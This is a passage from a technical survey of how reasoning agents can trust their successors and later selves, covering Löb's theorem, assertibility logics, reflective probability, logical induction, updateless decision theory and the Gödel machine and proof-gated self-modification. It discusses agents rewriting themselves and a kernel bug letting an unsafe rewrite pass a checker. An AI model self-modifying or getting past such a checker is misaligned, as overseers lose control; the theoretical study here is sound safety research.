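1. A contradiction in PA + Con(PA) amounts to a PA proof of □(0=1). So if there were such a selector proof, PA would prove "for every x, it is provable that x does not code a proof of □(0=1)".
2. Now reason in PA, and suppose □□(0=1). Then some x codes a proof of □(0=1), and a calculation confirms that it does, so it is provable that x codes such a proof.
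3. Together with line 1, this makes a contradiction provable, so □(0=1).
4. PA has therefore proved □□(0=1) → □(0=1). By Löb's theorem it proves □(0=1), which says that PA is inconsistent. PA is sound, so it proves no such thing.

The same limit applies to every theory that contains PA + Con(PA). Using one selector to certify another does not help either, since Gadsby shows that one layer of selectors can already prove everything that two layers can.

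### What counts as proving consistency

People in this debate disagree about whether Gödel's second theorem implies that a theory cannot prove its own consistency. They all accept the theorem itself, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of it.

Artemov argues that Con(PA) claims more than that PA is consistent, because it also concerns the extra elements of non-standard models. If so, PA may still be able to prove that it is consistent even though it cannot prove Con(PA). Artemov calls the usual inference, that PA cannot prove its own consistency because it cannot prove Con(PA), a "strengthening fallacy". History gives this view some support, because Hilbert asked for an operation that takes any derivation and shows that it does not end in a contradiction, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds. This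 is close to the definition of a selector proof.

The most persuasive example in the 2024 paper came from a question that Moshe Vardi asked in 2021. It concerns PA^ω, the theory obtained by adding to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. Any derivation in PA^ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to one of the theories in this sequence. Another axiom of PA^ω asserts that this theory is consistent, so the derivation does not end in 0=1. Vardi asked what is wrong with this as a proof, by the means of PA^ω, that PA^ω is consistent. Artemov answers that nothing is wrong, and it would indeed be strange to deny that it is a consistency proof. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) accepts that Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent, but notes that most logicians still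 use Con(T) as the consistency statement.

One objection is that the point about extra elements applies to every general statement of arithmetic. If Con(PA) expresses more than consistency, then the usual formula for Fermat's last theorem expresses more than the theorem. Artemov could accept this and reply that a selector proof would settle Fermat's last theorem just as well. It would for a mathematician who trusts PA, but the mathematician would be using that trust to infer "every case holds" from "every case is provable".

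The same step is hidden in Artemov's claim that PA proves its consistency is equivalent to the series C(0), C(1), C(2), … To prove this equivalence in PA, Artemov has to express "the series holds" as the sentence "every member of the series is true". PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), but it can prove neither of them. The selector proof establishes only that every member of the series is *provable*.

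People can reasonably disagree about whether a selector proof counts as a proof of consistency, but either way it does not let an agent infer A from □A. Grobner, who is sympathetic to the project, says that selector proofs provide no "general passage from provability to truth".

Artemov draws one conclusion that seems to go further, which is that PA can certify its own Π₁ theorems without outside trust. Suppose PA proves that the reservoir is safe at every step, and we ask why we should believe this about step 57. If step 57 were unsafe, a calculation would show it, and combining that calculation with the theorem would give a derivation of 0=1 with some code k. But the selector supplies a PA proof that k does not code a derivation of 0=1, so step 57 must be safe.

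But if there were such a k, PA would prove both that k codes a contradiction and that it does not. The selector's proof would then be one of two conflicting results from an inconsistent theory. To prefer it, we would have to trust PA already or rely on the informal argument about truth, and neither is part of the certificate that a machine could check.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's approach is to add a notion to the language that lies between provability and truth. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics that means a proof in the informal sense, and not a derivation in some particular theory. Write ■A for "A is assertible". Weaver gives these axioms:

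- ■(A and B) ↔ (■A and ■B)
- ■(A or B) ↔ (■A or ■B)
- ■(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, ■A(n)
- (for some n, ■A(n)) → ■(for some n, A(n))
- ■(A → B) → (■A → ■B)
- A → ■A

The last axiom, which Weaver calls capture, states that if A, then A is assertible. The logic is intuitionistic, so to assert "if A, then B" is to claim a way of turning any proof of A into a proof of B. Capture holds in this sense because anyone who has a proof of A can recognise it as one, and so has a proof that A is assertible. The axiom does not claim that every truth has a proof. Intuitionistic logic does not assume "A or not A". Weaver restores that principle for ordinary arithmetic but not for sentences that contain ■.

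Weaver leaves out the converse, ■A → A, which he calls release, because of the same circularity that makes □A → A suspect. Adding release would also make the system inconsistent, as a version of the liar paradox shows, using a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible".

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible. But capture gives ■L, a contradiction. So L is false.
2. With release, we would have ■L → L. Since L is false, L is not assertible.
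3. But that is what L says, so L is true, which contradicts line 1.

Without release, the argument stops at line 1. "Either L is assertible or it is not" is also a problem because it would let us derive ■(0=1), so the logic has to change.

Now take a theory S that contains PA, and let S■ be S with the symbol ■, the axioms above, induction for the new formulas, and one further axiom stating that all of these axioms are assertible. (That further axiom is itself assertible, by capture.) S■ can then prove, by induction on the length of proofs, that every line of every proof in S■ is assertible:

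for every sentence A, if S■ proves A, then ■A

This is a single sentence that covers proofs using the new symbol and the new axioms, so there is no need to move from one theory to the next. It also lets S■ go further than selector proofs do. S■ proves that each instance of its own consistency is provable, and therefore that each instance is assertible. The axiom for "for every n" then implies that the general statement is assertible, which gives ■Con(S■).

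By Gödel's second theorem, S■ cannot prove Con(S■). It would need release to get from ■Con(S■) to Con(S■). An agent that reasons in S■ and knows that A is provable in S■ can therefore conclude that A is assertible, but it cannot in general conclude A.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver closes the remaining gap with a rule of action instead of an axiom. Under this *box rule*, if A licenses an act, so does ■A. Together with the theorem above, the rule handles all four situations in which a machine seemed to have good enough grounds to act but no licence. In the disjunctive case, for example, the machine has proved "A or □A". ■A follows from A by capture and from □A by the theorem, so the machine has ■A either way.

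The rule avoids going too far in the way that ignoring provability claims did. In S■ one can go from □A to ■A but not back, so a provability claim in the "if" part of a conditional stays there.

Acting on ■A without being able to infer A is risky if S■ can prove ■A when A is false. Weaver proves that this cannot happen if S is sound and A is a sentence of arithmetic. If such an A is false, S■ does not prove A, ■A, ■■A, or A with any larger number of these symbols in front. The proof sorts sentences into levels of falsehood. False arithmetical sentences are at level 0, ■A is at level 1 if A is at level 0, and so on. The proof then shows that no axiom of S■ is at any level and that the rules of inference never lead to a sentence that is. S must be sound because a false axiom of S would be at level 0.

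N is an example of why the theorem needs that condition. N proves that PA is inconsistent, so N■ proves that 0=1 is one of its own theorems. It then proves ■(0=1) by the theorem about assertibility, and ■A for every A, since everything follows from 0=1. N■ never contradicts itself, but the box rule permits a machine that reasons in it to do anything, including opening all the gates in a flood.

The reason N■ stays consistent also shows how little the certificate establishes on its own. All the axioms for ■ come out true if we read "assertible" as a property of every sentence, including 0=1. So if S is consistent, S■ can never prove of any sentence that it is not assertible. "All my theorems are assertible" is useful only if false sentences are not assertible, and to conclude that, one has to reason from outside the theory and already believe that S is sound.

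Weaver's system therefore seems to shift the soundness assumption from the machine to its designer. The machine no longer needs □A → A as a premise, which is a gain, but whoever programs it to follow the box rule relies on the soundness of S, which the machine cannot check. For a machine that reasons in the set theory ZFC, Weaver expects that proving the corresponding safety theorem would require inaccessible cardinals, so the designer would have to accept stronger axioms than the machine uses.

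Weaver adds new constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … and axioms stating that each is 1 more than the next, so that an agent can put a successor in charge. Agent i may take an action only after proving that, if it takes the action, then ■■…■(the goal is achieved), with κᵢ copies of ■. Suppose the first agent can prove that the second will act and will follow the rule for agent 2. The second agent's proof then supplies κ₂ copies of ■, and the theorem about assertibility adds one more. The total is κ₁, so the first agent may put the second in charge, and the second may do the same for a third.

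All the agents share one theory, and none has to be weaker than the one before. But the constants cannot all stand for ordinary numbers, because they go down by 1 forever. Each proof uses only finitely many of the constants, and ordinary numbers can satisfy the axioms for those, so the theory is consistent if its base theory is. In Fallenstein's theory P, by contrast, κ can be any ordinary number. Weaver admits that the system is odd and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a more standard solution.

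### Changing what "for every number" means

In *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, Ford (2026) changes the logic more thoroughly than Weaver does. The usual proofs of Gödel's theorems assume classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false. In Ford's arithmetic, a sentence can be neither, and computation determines which sentences are true. A statement about all numbers is true when the system's own search for proofs certifies it for an unspecified number, and false when the search refutes it for some particular number.

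For such statements, an agent may infer A from the system's certificate, because the certificate is what makes A true. But A then has a different meaning. An agent that has established in this sense that the reservoir is safe at every step still needs to know that the water will stay behind the wall at each actual step, which requires the proof search to be right about actual numbers. The system also has to be extended before it can prove its own consistency. According to Artemov's survey, Ford derives the consistency sentence in a later paper by adding a new rule of inference, which makes the system strictly stronger.

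## Agents that reason by probability and assume their later judgment is good

The agents discussed so far could act only on proofs, or on something that stood in for a proof. An agent that works with probabilities could instead put its successor in charge because it is 99.9% sure that the successor will keep the reservoir safe. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem, which stops the proof-based agent from approving an equal, does not hold for degrees of belief. That removes an obstacle, but Demski points out that Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent trusts its successors. Later results show that some do, but each requires an assumption about the agent's later judgment.

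### Where Löb's argument stops

For degrees of belief, the counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that if a system proves "if this system assigns A a probability of at least 90%, then A", it proves A.

This fails when A is 0=1. A system that includes the basic laws of probability can prove that it assigns probability 0 to 0=1. It can therefore prove "if 0=1 has probability at least 90%, then 0=1", because the "if" part is false. Yet it does not prove 0=1. The corresponding conditional for proofs, "if T proves 0=1, then 0=1", amounts to Con(T), which T cannot prove.

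The proof of Löb's theorem breaks at line 6, which relies on D3, □A → □□A. The version of D3 for certainty is "if A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1". *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that this principle is inconsistent even with a minimal set of axioms for probability. The inconsistency can be derived from a sentence L that is equivalent to "L does not have probability 1".

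1. Suppose L has probability 1. By the principle, it also has probability 1 that L has probability 1. That would make L false, so not-L has probability 1.
2. L and not-L cannot both have probability 1. So L does not have probability 1.
3. That is what L says, so the axioms prove L. Whatever they prove has probability 1, which contradicts line 2.

A slightly blurred D3 avoids this. If A has probability at least 90%, the system can be certain that A's probability is at least 89.99%, or any other figure below 90%. Löb's argument starts from a sentence L equivalent to "if L has probability at least 90%, then A". With the blurred D3, it reaches only "if L has probability at least 90.01%, then A" (or the same statement with any other figure above 90%). This is weaker than L, so the argument cannot continue.

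### Deferring to tomorrow's opinion

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for trusting one's own later opinions, which he called the reflection principle. Under this rule, your probability now for a claim A, given that your probability for A will be r at some later time, should also be r. The rule resembles the reflection principles of arithmetic but is about degrees of belief.

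Suppose an engineer will read an inspection report on a wall tomorrow. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the report will leave her 90% sure that the wall will hold, and a 25% chance that it will leave her only 50% sure. Supposing that she will be 90% sure tomorrow, she should be 90% sure now, and likewise for 50%. Her probability today should then be 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%. If she said 60% today, she would expect her probability to rise by 20 points on average, and she might as well raise it now.

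Spohn notes that the idea does not depend on probabilities. In 1968 Robert Binkley analysed the surprise examination paradox using a version for all-or-nothing belief, under which you should believe A now if you now believe that you will believe A tomorrow. This is much like the rule that lets a theory assert A once it has proved □A.

The standard counterexample to van Fraassen's principle is a person who foresees that their judgment will become unreliable. They have taken a drug that will make them 99% sure tomorrow that they can fly. The principle implies that, supposing the drug works, they should already be 99% sure. They should not be, and they should ask a friend to stop them from trying to fly. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) rejects the principle in both its verbal and its mathematical form.

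A common response is to restrict the principle to cases in which the later opinion comes from learning more and reasoning well. Ordinary probability theory supports the restricted principle. If the engineer will learn whether the report is good and will update correctly, her probability today is already the weighted average of her two possible probabilities tomorrow. But she has to assume that she will update correctly. Someone on the drug could make the same assumption and do the same arithmetic, just as the guru's disciple could go through the same steps as the mathematician who trusts PA.

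### A probability function that describes itself

An agent that follows the reflection principle needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, and these statements lead to versions of the liar paradox. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep most of the properties one would want such probabilities to have. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable.

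They start with a theory such as ZFC and add a symbol P to its language, which is supposed to stand for the function that assigns probabilities to all the sentences, including those that contain P. The function has to be coherent, which means that its values come from some way of weighting the models of the theory: P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. It also has to satisfy this schema for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

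if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

So if the probability of A is in fact between 0.6 and 0.7, the function is certain of that.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why the schema cannot also hold in the other direction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the schema would make "P(G) < 1" certain. G would then be certain too, so P(G) would be 1, which is a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be 1, which means "P(G) < 1" is also certain. The reverse schema would then imply that P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

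With only the one direction, such sentences get a definite probability. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3".

- If P(G) were above 0.3, the function would be certain of this, and hence certain that G is false. P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) were below 0.3, the function would be certain of this, and P(G) would be 1.
- So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

The function assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and does the same for every narrower interval around 0.3. It can't assign probability 1 to P(G) being exactly 0.3, because it would then have to assign probability 0 to G. It assigns probability 0.3 to P(G) being slightly below 0.3. Such a function can therefore represent its own values only to within an arbitrarily small error, because representing them exactly would bring the paradox back.

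The theorem is that for any consistent theory of this kind, some coherent function gives the theory's axioms probability 1 and satisfies the schema. The proof takes any coherent function Q and lists all the true statements of the form "a < Q(A) < b". It then matches Q with the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every statement on the list, with P in place of Q. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some function belongs to its own set, which means it assigns probability 1 to every true statement of this form about itself.

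The proof does not give a way to find the function, and no program could compute its values even approximately, because such a program could separate the theory's provable sentences from its refutable ones, which is impossible. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* handles the paradoxical sentences differently. It builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth and gives some of them only a range of probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1.

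### What the function cannot believe about itself

The schema is true of P, but P cannot be certain that it is. Suppose P were certain of its own coherence and of the general statement that the schema holds for all A, a and b. Let G again be equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

1. If P(G) were below 1, then by the schema P(G) would be 1. P can follow this argument, so it is certain that P(G) = 1.
2. "P(G) = 1" implies that G is false, so P gives G probability 0.
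3. By the schema, which really does hold, P is then certain that P(G) < 0.5. This contradicts line 1.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves the stronger result that P must give probability 0 to the combination of its own coherence and the general schema, although P can be certain of its coherence alone. Here too, a system can follow a principle that it cannot assert in general. The result rules out the hope that a system could start with a small probability for its own reflection principle and become more trusting by repeatedly conditioning on it.

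Agents that reason by probability also face the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a line of agents, each of which presses a button unless it is certain that a later agent will. The agents get their probabilities from an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose the oracle put the chance that agent 5 or a later agent presses the button below 100%. It would then have to do the same for agent 6 onwards, so agent 5 would press the button and the chance would be 100%, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore always give 100%, but its answers remain consistent even if none of the agents presses the button. According to the same post, Christiano's logic also fails this test.

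### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that a computer can carry out, at least in principle. While a slow process lists the theorems of some theory T day by day, the procedure assigns probabilities to sentences, most of which the process has not yet reached. The paper treats each probability as a market price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

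The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, a common standard for a fast program. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Exploiting the market means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Prices that can't be exploited have many useful properties. For instance, if no fast program can predict the late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends towards 10 cents, since at any other price a trader could profit by always buying or always selling.

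The self-trust theorem covers any list of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, … that a fast program can write down. Choose a threshold p, and for each day n a later day f(n). Let w be 0 if the price of Aₙ on day f(n) is p or less, 1 if it is above p by more than a small margin, and something in between if it is only just above p. Write [Aₙ] for the number that is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, in the inductor's expectations on day n,

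the expected value of [Aₙ] × w is at least p times the expected value of w, minus an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Dividing by the expected value of w gives, roughly, one half of van Fraassen's principle: if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of Aₙ, its probability for Aₙ under that supposition is at least 95%, even if Aₙ currently looks unlikely.

The theorem needs the sliding weight w because of sentences like "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". This sentence is false if the later price is 0.5 or more, so an inductor that supposes such a price should not defer to it at all. A sharp cut-off would therefore make the theorem false. With the sliding weight, the inductor can reject its later opinion when the price is exactly 0.5 and accept it when the price is only known to be extremely close to 0.5.

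The inductor learns to trust its later prices, without an axiom requiring it to, because a trader could make money from the pattern if the inductor kept undervaluing sentences that it would later price higher.

If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor also becomes almost certain by day n, for large enough n, that T has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than f(n) symbols. But if T is PA, the probability it gives to Con(PA), the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

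### What holds only in the limit

All these results describe what happens as n grows, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their bounds on the rate of convergence are poor. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". The prices can be badly wrong on any given day, and an inductor can make any finite number of silly mistakes and still meet the definition. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". That is a fair description of the limit, but an agent that has to decide today whether to hand over the gates cannot tell from the theorem whether enough days have passed for that trust to be justified.

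Dividing by the expected value of w also hides how much the error matters when that value is small. Suppose that the error on day n is 0.01, and that the inductor sees only a 1% chance that it will later be more than 95% sure of Aₙ. The theorem then guarantees only that the expected value of [Aₙ] × w is at least 0.0095 − 0.01, which is negative and so rules nothing out. The inductor could assign Aₙ zero probability conditional on later coming to believe it. The guarantee is therefore weakest for surprising changes of mind, arguably the cases where an agent would most want to know whether to trust its later self.

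### What the market takes for granted

The proof that logical inductors exist is a construction, and it takes the list of theorems as given. It has three parts:

- One routine sets the prices for each day so that a given trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, provided that the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. The gains over all days then add up to less than a dollar.
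- A second stops any trader whose losses would exceed a budget.
- A third combines all the fast traders into a single one, which the first routine then defeats.

On day n, the definition of exploitation uses only the assignments of truth values that agree with the theorems listed so far, so the set of possible outcomes narrows as the list grows. If a false statement is listed as a theorem, bets on it therefore pay out as if it were true.

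Suppose we build the inductor on N, the theory with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. N is consistent, so the construction works and the self-trust theorem holds. The inductor's probability that PA is inconsistent goes to 1, but for any computable bound, it also becomes almost certain that no proof of a contradiction in PA is shorter than that bound. The inductor trusts its later probabilities, even though they stay close to 1 for the false axiom forever.

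If T is inconsistent, any prices count as unexploitable. Once the list contains contradictory theorems, no assignment of truth values agrees with it, so there is no assignment under which a trader could profit. The market separates traders who predict the theorems well from those who predict them badly, but it has no way to test the theorems themselves.

### Trust as leaving the later self alone

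In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport define trust by what an agent would do. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. A design tiles if its earlier agent-moments trust its later ones.

Many ordinary agent designs give the agent reason to distrust its later judgment. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. But an agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, because by then paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore want to modify itself so that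 it would pay.

Demski and colleagues study *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed to deal with such cases. A UDT agent judges its options by the probabilities it started with, and does what it would have chosen in advance for the situation it is now in. Of the two versions, UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, which specify an action for every possible observation, and picks the best, while UDT 1.0 picks each action separately when the observation arises.

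In this model, some actions modify the agent by forcing its response to certain later observations. Each of these actions has a look-alike that leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its circuits. Replacing every self-modification with its look-alike, and writing the forced responses directly into the policy, gives a new policy with the same outward behaviour as the original.

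The first theorem needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, which is that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected value. Without an assumption like this, agents could do worse simply because they left themselves unmodified.

**Theorem 1.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself.

Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves the same outwardly but modifies nothing. Under the fairness assumption the two are equally good, so UDT 1.1 could have picked the counterpart.

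Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice at the start, so it never has to trust its judgment at another time. This setup also violates the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor without working out in advance everything the successor will do.

UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button, forgets the choice, and chooses again. Two green choices earn it $10, two red ones earn it $5, and one of each earns it nothing. If it assigns a probability above two thirds to its other choice being red, red is the better choice now, although always choosing green would be best. An agent in this position has a good reason to modify itself. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming *policy coordination*, which means that if some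 policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in that policy, considered singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's actual action.

**Theorem 2.** Under policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

1. Suppose that in some situation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every ordinary action.
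2. Take the policy with the same outward behaviour as the agent's own but no self-modification. By fairness, it is just as good overall.
3. By coordination, its action in this situation looks at least as good as m.
4. That action is an ordinary one, which contradicts line 1.

Demski and colleagues say bluntly that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The proof does not depend on how the agent makes those decisions.

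### Faith in a choice that the agent has not made yet

Their third theorem tries to do better by having the agent reason about its own procedure. It limits self-modification severely: an action can force only one later response, and that response cannot itself be a self-modification. Suppose that m is such an action and that it forces the response r. The proof compares m with the agent's ordinary options:

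1. Doing m is worth the same as doing its look-alike now and r later. (This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.)
2. That is worth at most as much as the best pair of actions, with an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. The best pair is worth at most as much as the best ordinary action now, *given* that later the agent does "whatever belongs to the best pair". This is the assumption called *Faith in Joint Argmax*, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value.
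4. The agent is certain that the later action in the best pair is also the one that looks best by itself. This is another coordination assumption. So "whatever belongs to the best pair" can become "whatever looks best by itself".
5. The agent is certain that it will do whatever looks best by itself, because that is how UDT 1.0 works. Supposing it therefore changes nothing, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

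So m is no better than some ordinary action. This reasoning satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent needs to know only how it will decide later, not what it will do.

Line 3 matters most. Suppose that on Friday the reservoir agent will choose whether to open gate 4. By the estimates it will use, opening the gate is worth 70 and leaving it shut is worth 60. But the agent has not yet compared the two, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will choose to leave the gate shut. It therefore values its unknown choice at 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60, or 69. Forcing the gate open is worth 70, so the agent would rather modify itself. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value its unknown choice at no less than 70.

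Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent assumes that whatever its later self picks is as good as the best option, which is roughly the counterpart for decisions of □A → A, the proof-based agent's assumption that whatever its successor proves is true. Unlike the proof-based agent, the probabilistic agent can believe its assumption without being blocked by Löb's theorem.

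The agent can also be wrong to believe that its later judgment is good, because all the expected values in the three theorems come from its own probabilities. If the Friday calculation has a bug that the agent does not suspect, the agent will trust the calculation fully and leave it alone. The person on the drug who is looking forward to flying also sees no need for changes.

The proof also nests expectations inside expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest Christiano's framework for this, but no computer could run it. They would prefer to build on logical induction, but UDT judges everything by the agent's earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor can be almost anything.

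One repair that Demski and colleagues describe, an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, makes van Fraassen's principle true by definition. Given that the market's prices on some later day will be Q, the probability of any sentence is defined as its price in Q. This leaves open how likely each Q is. An agent can meet all of Eisenstat's constraints by being certain that the prices will stay exactly as they are. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent would then have given probability 0 to any change in the prices.

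### When the faith is only nearly right

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, allows Faith in Joint Argmax to fall short by an amount ε. Because the argument uses this assumption only once and no other step magnifies the error, the agent can prefer a self-modification to its best ordinary action by at most ε. In the Friday example, ε is 1.

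The follow-up argues that an agent can learn to make the error small. In each round, the agent faces the same kind of decision, sees the reward and improves its estimates. Under suitable conditions, the average error over all rounds goes to zero, and so do the errors that arise at lines 4 and 5 when the agent is no longer certain of those steps. This replaces an assumption about the agent's foresight with assumptions about its experience, which seem much easier to meet.

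But the average error can go to zero while individual errors stay large. If the agent makes an error of size 1 in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its average error after 1,000 rounds is only 0.003, but the errors of size 1 never stop. This may be acceptable if each mistake costs a little money, but the low average is little reassurance if one of the options in a bad round is an irreversible change to the agent. Demski and colleagues had already noted that an agent cannot learn from experience how good permanent self-modifications are, because it never sees all their consequences.

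Learning the values is not enough for line 4 either. The follow-up offers two ways to secure it. One is to assume that the agent's choices in different situations are suitably independent. A weaker condition, which the agent can check, also works, but the agent may then miss the best policy. The other way is to commit the agent to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent need not actually modify itself, since the look-alikes supply the same information. For the reservoir agent, however, the combinations would include opening all the gates during a flood.

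The result also requires the later self to use the same market prices as the earlier one. A successor that ran its own inductor would produce a second set of prices, and the follow-up leaves open how an agent could come to trust them. The reservoir agent originally faced this problem when deciding whether to put a different, faster machine in charge.

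## Self-improving programs that rely on a fixed checker or on tests

A program that rewrites itself can be designed to judge each new version with a proof checker it cannot alter, or by running the new version on test problems, instead of relying on its own reasoning. Researchers have built both kinds of program. An older, theoretical design called the Gödel machine may rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, and assumes that its axioms are true.

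### A machine that must prove each rewrite useful

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a computer that starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and may be quite bad at it. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, including the search itself. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would be useful, the machine carries it out.

"Useful" has an exact meaning. The machine has a single life, and its utility u is typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of that life. It may switch to a new program only after proving a *target theorem*:

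u(switch to the new program now) > u(carry on with the present program)

The designer supplies the axioms for these proofs. There are six groups:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- **Rewards:** which inputs count as rewards or punishments, and what each instruction and action costs.
- **Environment:** what the designer knows about how the world responds to the machine.
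- **Uncertainty:** the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of text.
- **Initial state:** what the memory contains at the start, including the machine's own code. (This is not circular, since a program can print its own text.)
- **Utility:** the function u.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that these axioms are consistent. It states that when the machine has proved a target theorem, switching at once is worth more than continuing to search for a different rewrite. This follows because the value of continuing already includes every rewrite that the search might find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, continuing would be worth more than switching, and the machine could not have proved the opposite.

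That last step needs the axioms to be sound, not just consistent. Suppose the axioms for a machine at the reservoir wrongly state that holding gate 4 open always earns the largest possible reward. These axioms may well be consistent, and the machine can then prove that it should switch to a program that only holds the gate open. Schmidhuber mentions that where one simple action earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher because it no longer needs it. If the reservoir machine did this, it would have no way to reconsider the switch.

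Evidence against a false axiom could make things worse. The machine can derive theorems about the contents of its own memory, including inputs from outside. If an axiom rules out rain in June and a sensor reports rain in June, the machine can derive a contradiction, and from that a target theorem for any program. To avoid this, Schmidhuber recommends using probabilities. If the axiom gives rain in June a 0.1% chance, rain is unlikely but does not contradict the axiom. He also recommends probabilities for describing the hardware, because real hardware makes errors.

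The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a target theorem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is useful mainly because it finds good rewrites sooner. The obvious argument that those rewrites will be good needs the premise "if the axioms prove a rewrite useful, it is useful" for rewrites the machine has not seen yet. The reservoir agent failed to approve its successor at this same step, and Löb's theorem seems to block the step here too. The difficulty disappears if the new program will never need another proof, for example because it only has to press a lever that always gives the maximum reward.

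Schmidhuber answers those who worry about destructive later rewrites that the first rewrite must be provably useful with all later ones taken into account. This is correct, but it means a single proof has to cover everything that follows.

The machine may change its axioms and its utility function if it can prove from the current ones that the change is useful. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality theorem to a different design, in which the axioms and the utility function are read-only data supplied from outside. The program therefore cannot corrupt them or fix errors in them.

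### A checker for changes to a programming language

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. In some languages, a running program can change its interpreter's rules. This makes it very hard to prove anything about the program, because the meaning of its instructions may change while it runs. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes allowing such changes only when they come with a proof.

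The proposal has three parts. The *substrate* is the system to be changed, here an interpreter. The *proposer* suggests a change and supplies a proof, and may be a person, a language model or a search program. The *gate* uses Lean's kernel to check the proof, so nobody needs to trust the proposer. The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that every expression that already had a value keeps it.

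In Amin's examples, the operation comes first, so (+ 1 2) has the value 3. The expression (2 3 4) ordinarily has no value, because 2 is not an operation. One proposal changes the rule for applying operations so that a number at the front is multiplied by the numbers after it. Now (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The proposal comes with a proof that it is a conservative extension, and the gate accepts it.

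Another proposal doubles every numerical result, which would turn (+ 1 2) into 6. The change is not a conservative extension, so no valid proof exists, and the kernel rejects the proposal before it can take effect.

Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the gate checks each proof as it arrives without assuming that whatever Lean proves is true. The interpreter's users do assume this. If the kernel had a bug like the ones that let Lean accept a proof of False in 2026, someone could get the gate to accept the doubling rule.

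The gate also checks much less than a target theorem would establish. A rule that gave (2 3 4) the value 7 would be useless, but it would still be a conservative extension.

### Gates that a program can change

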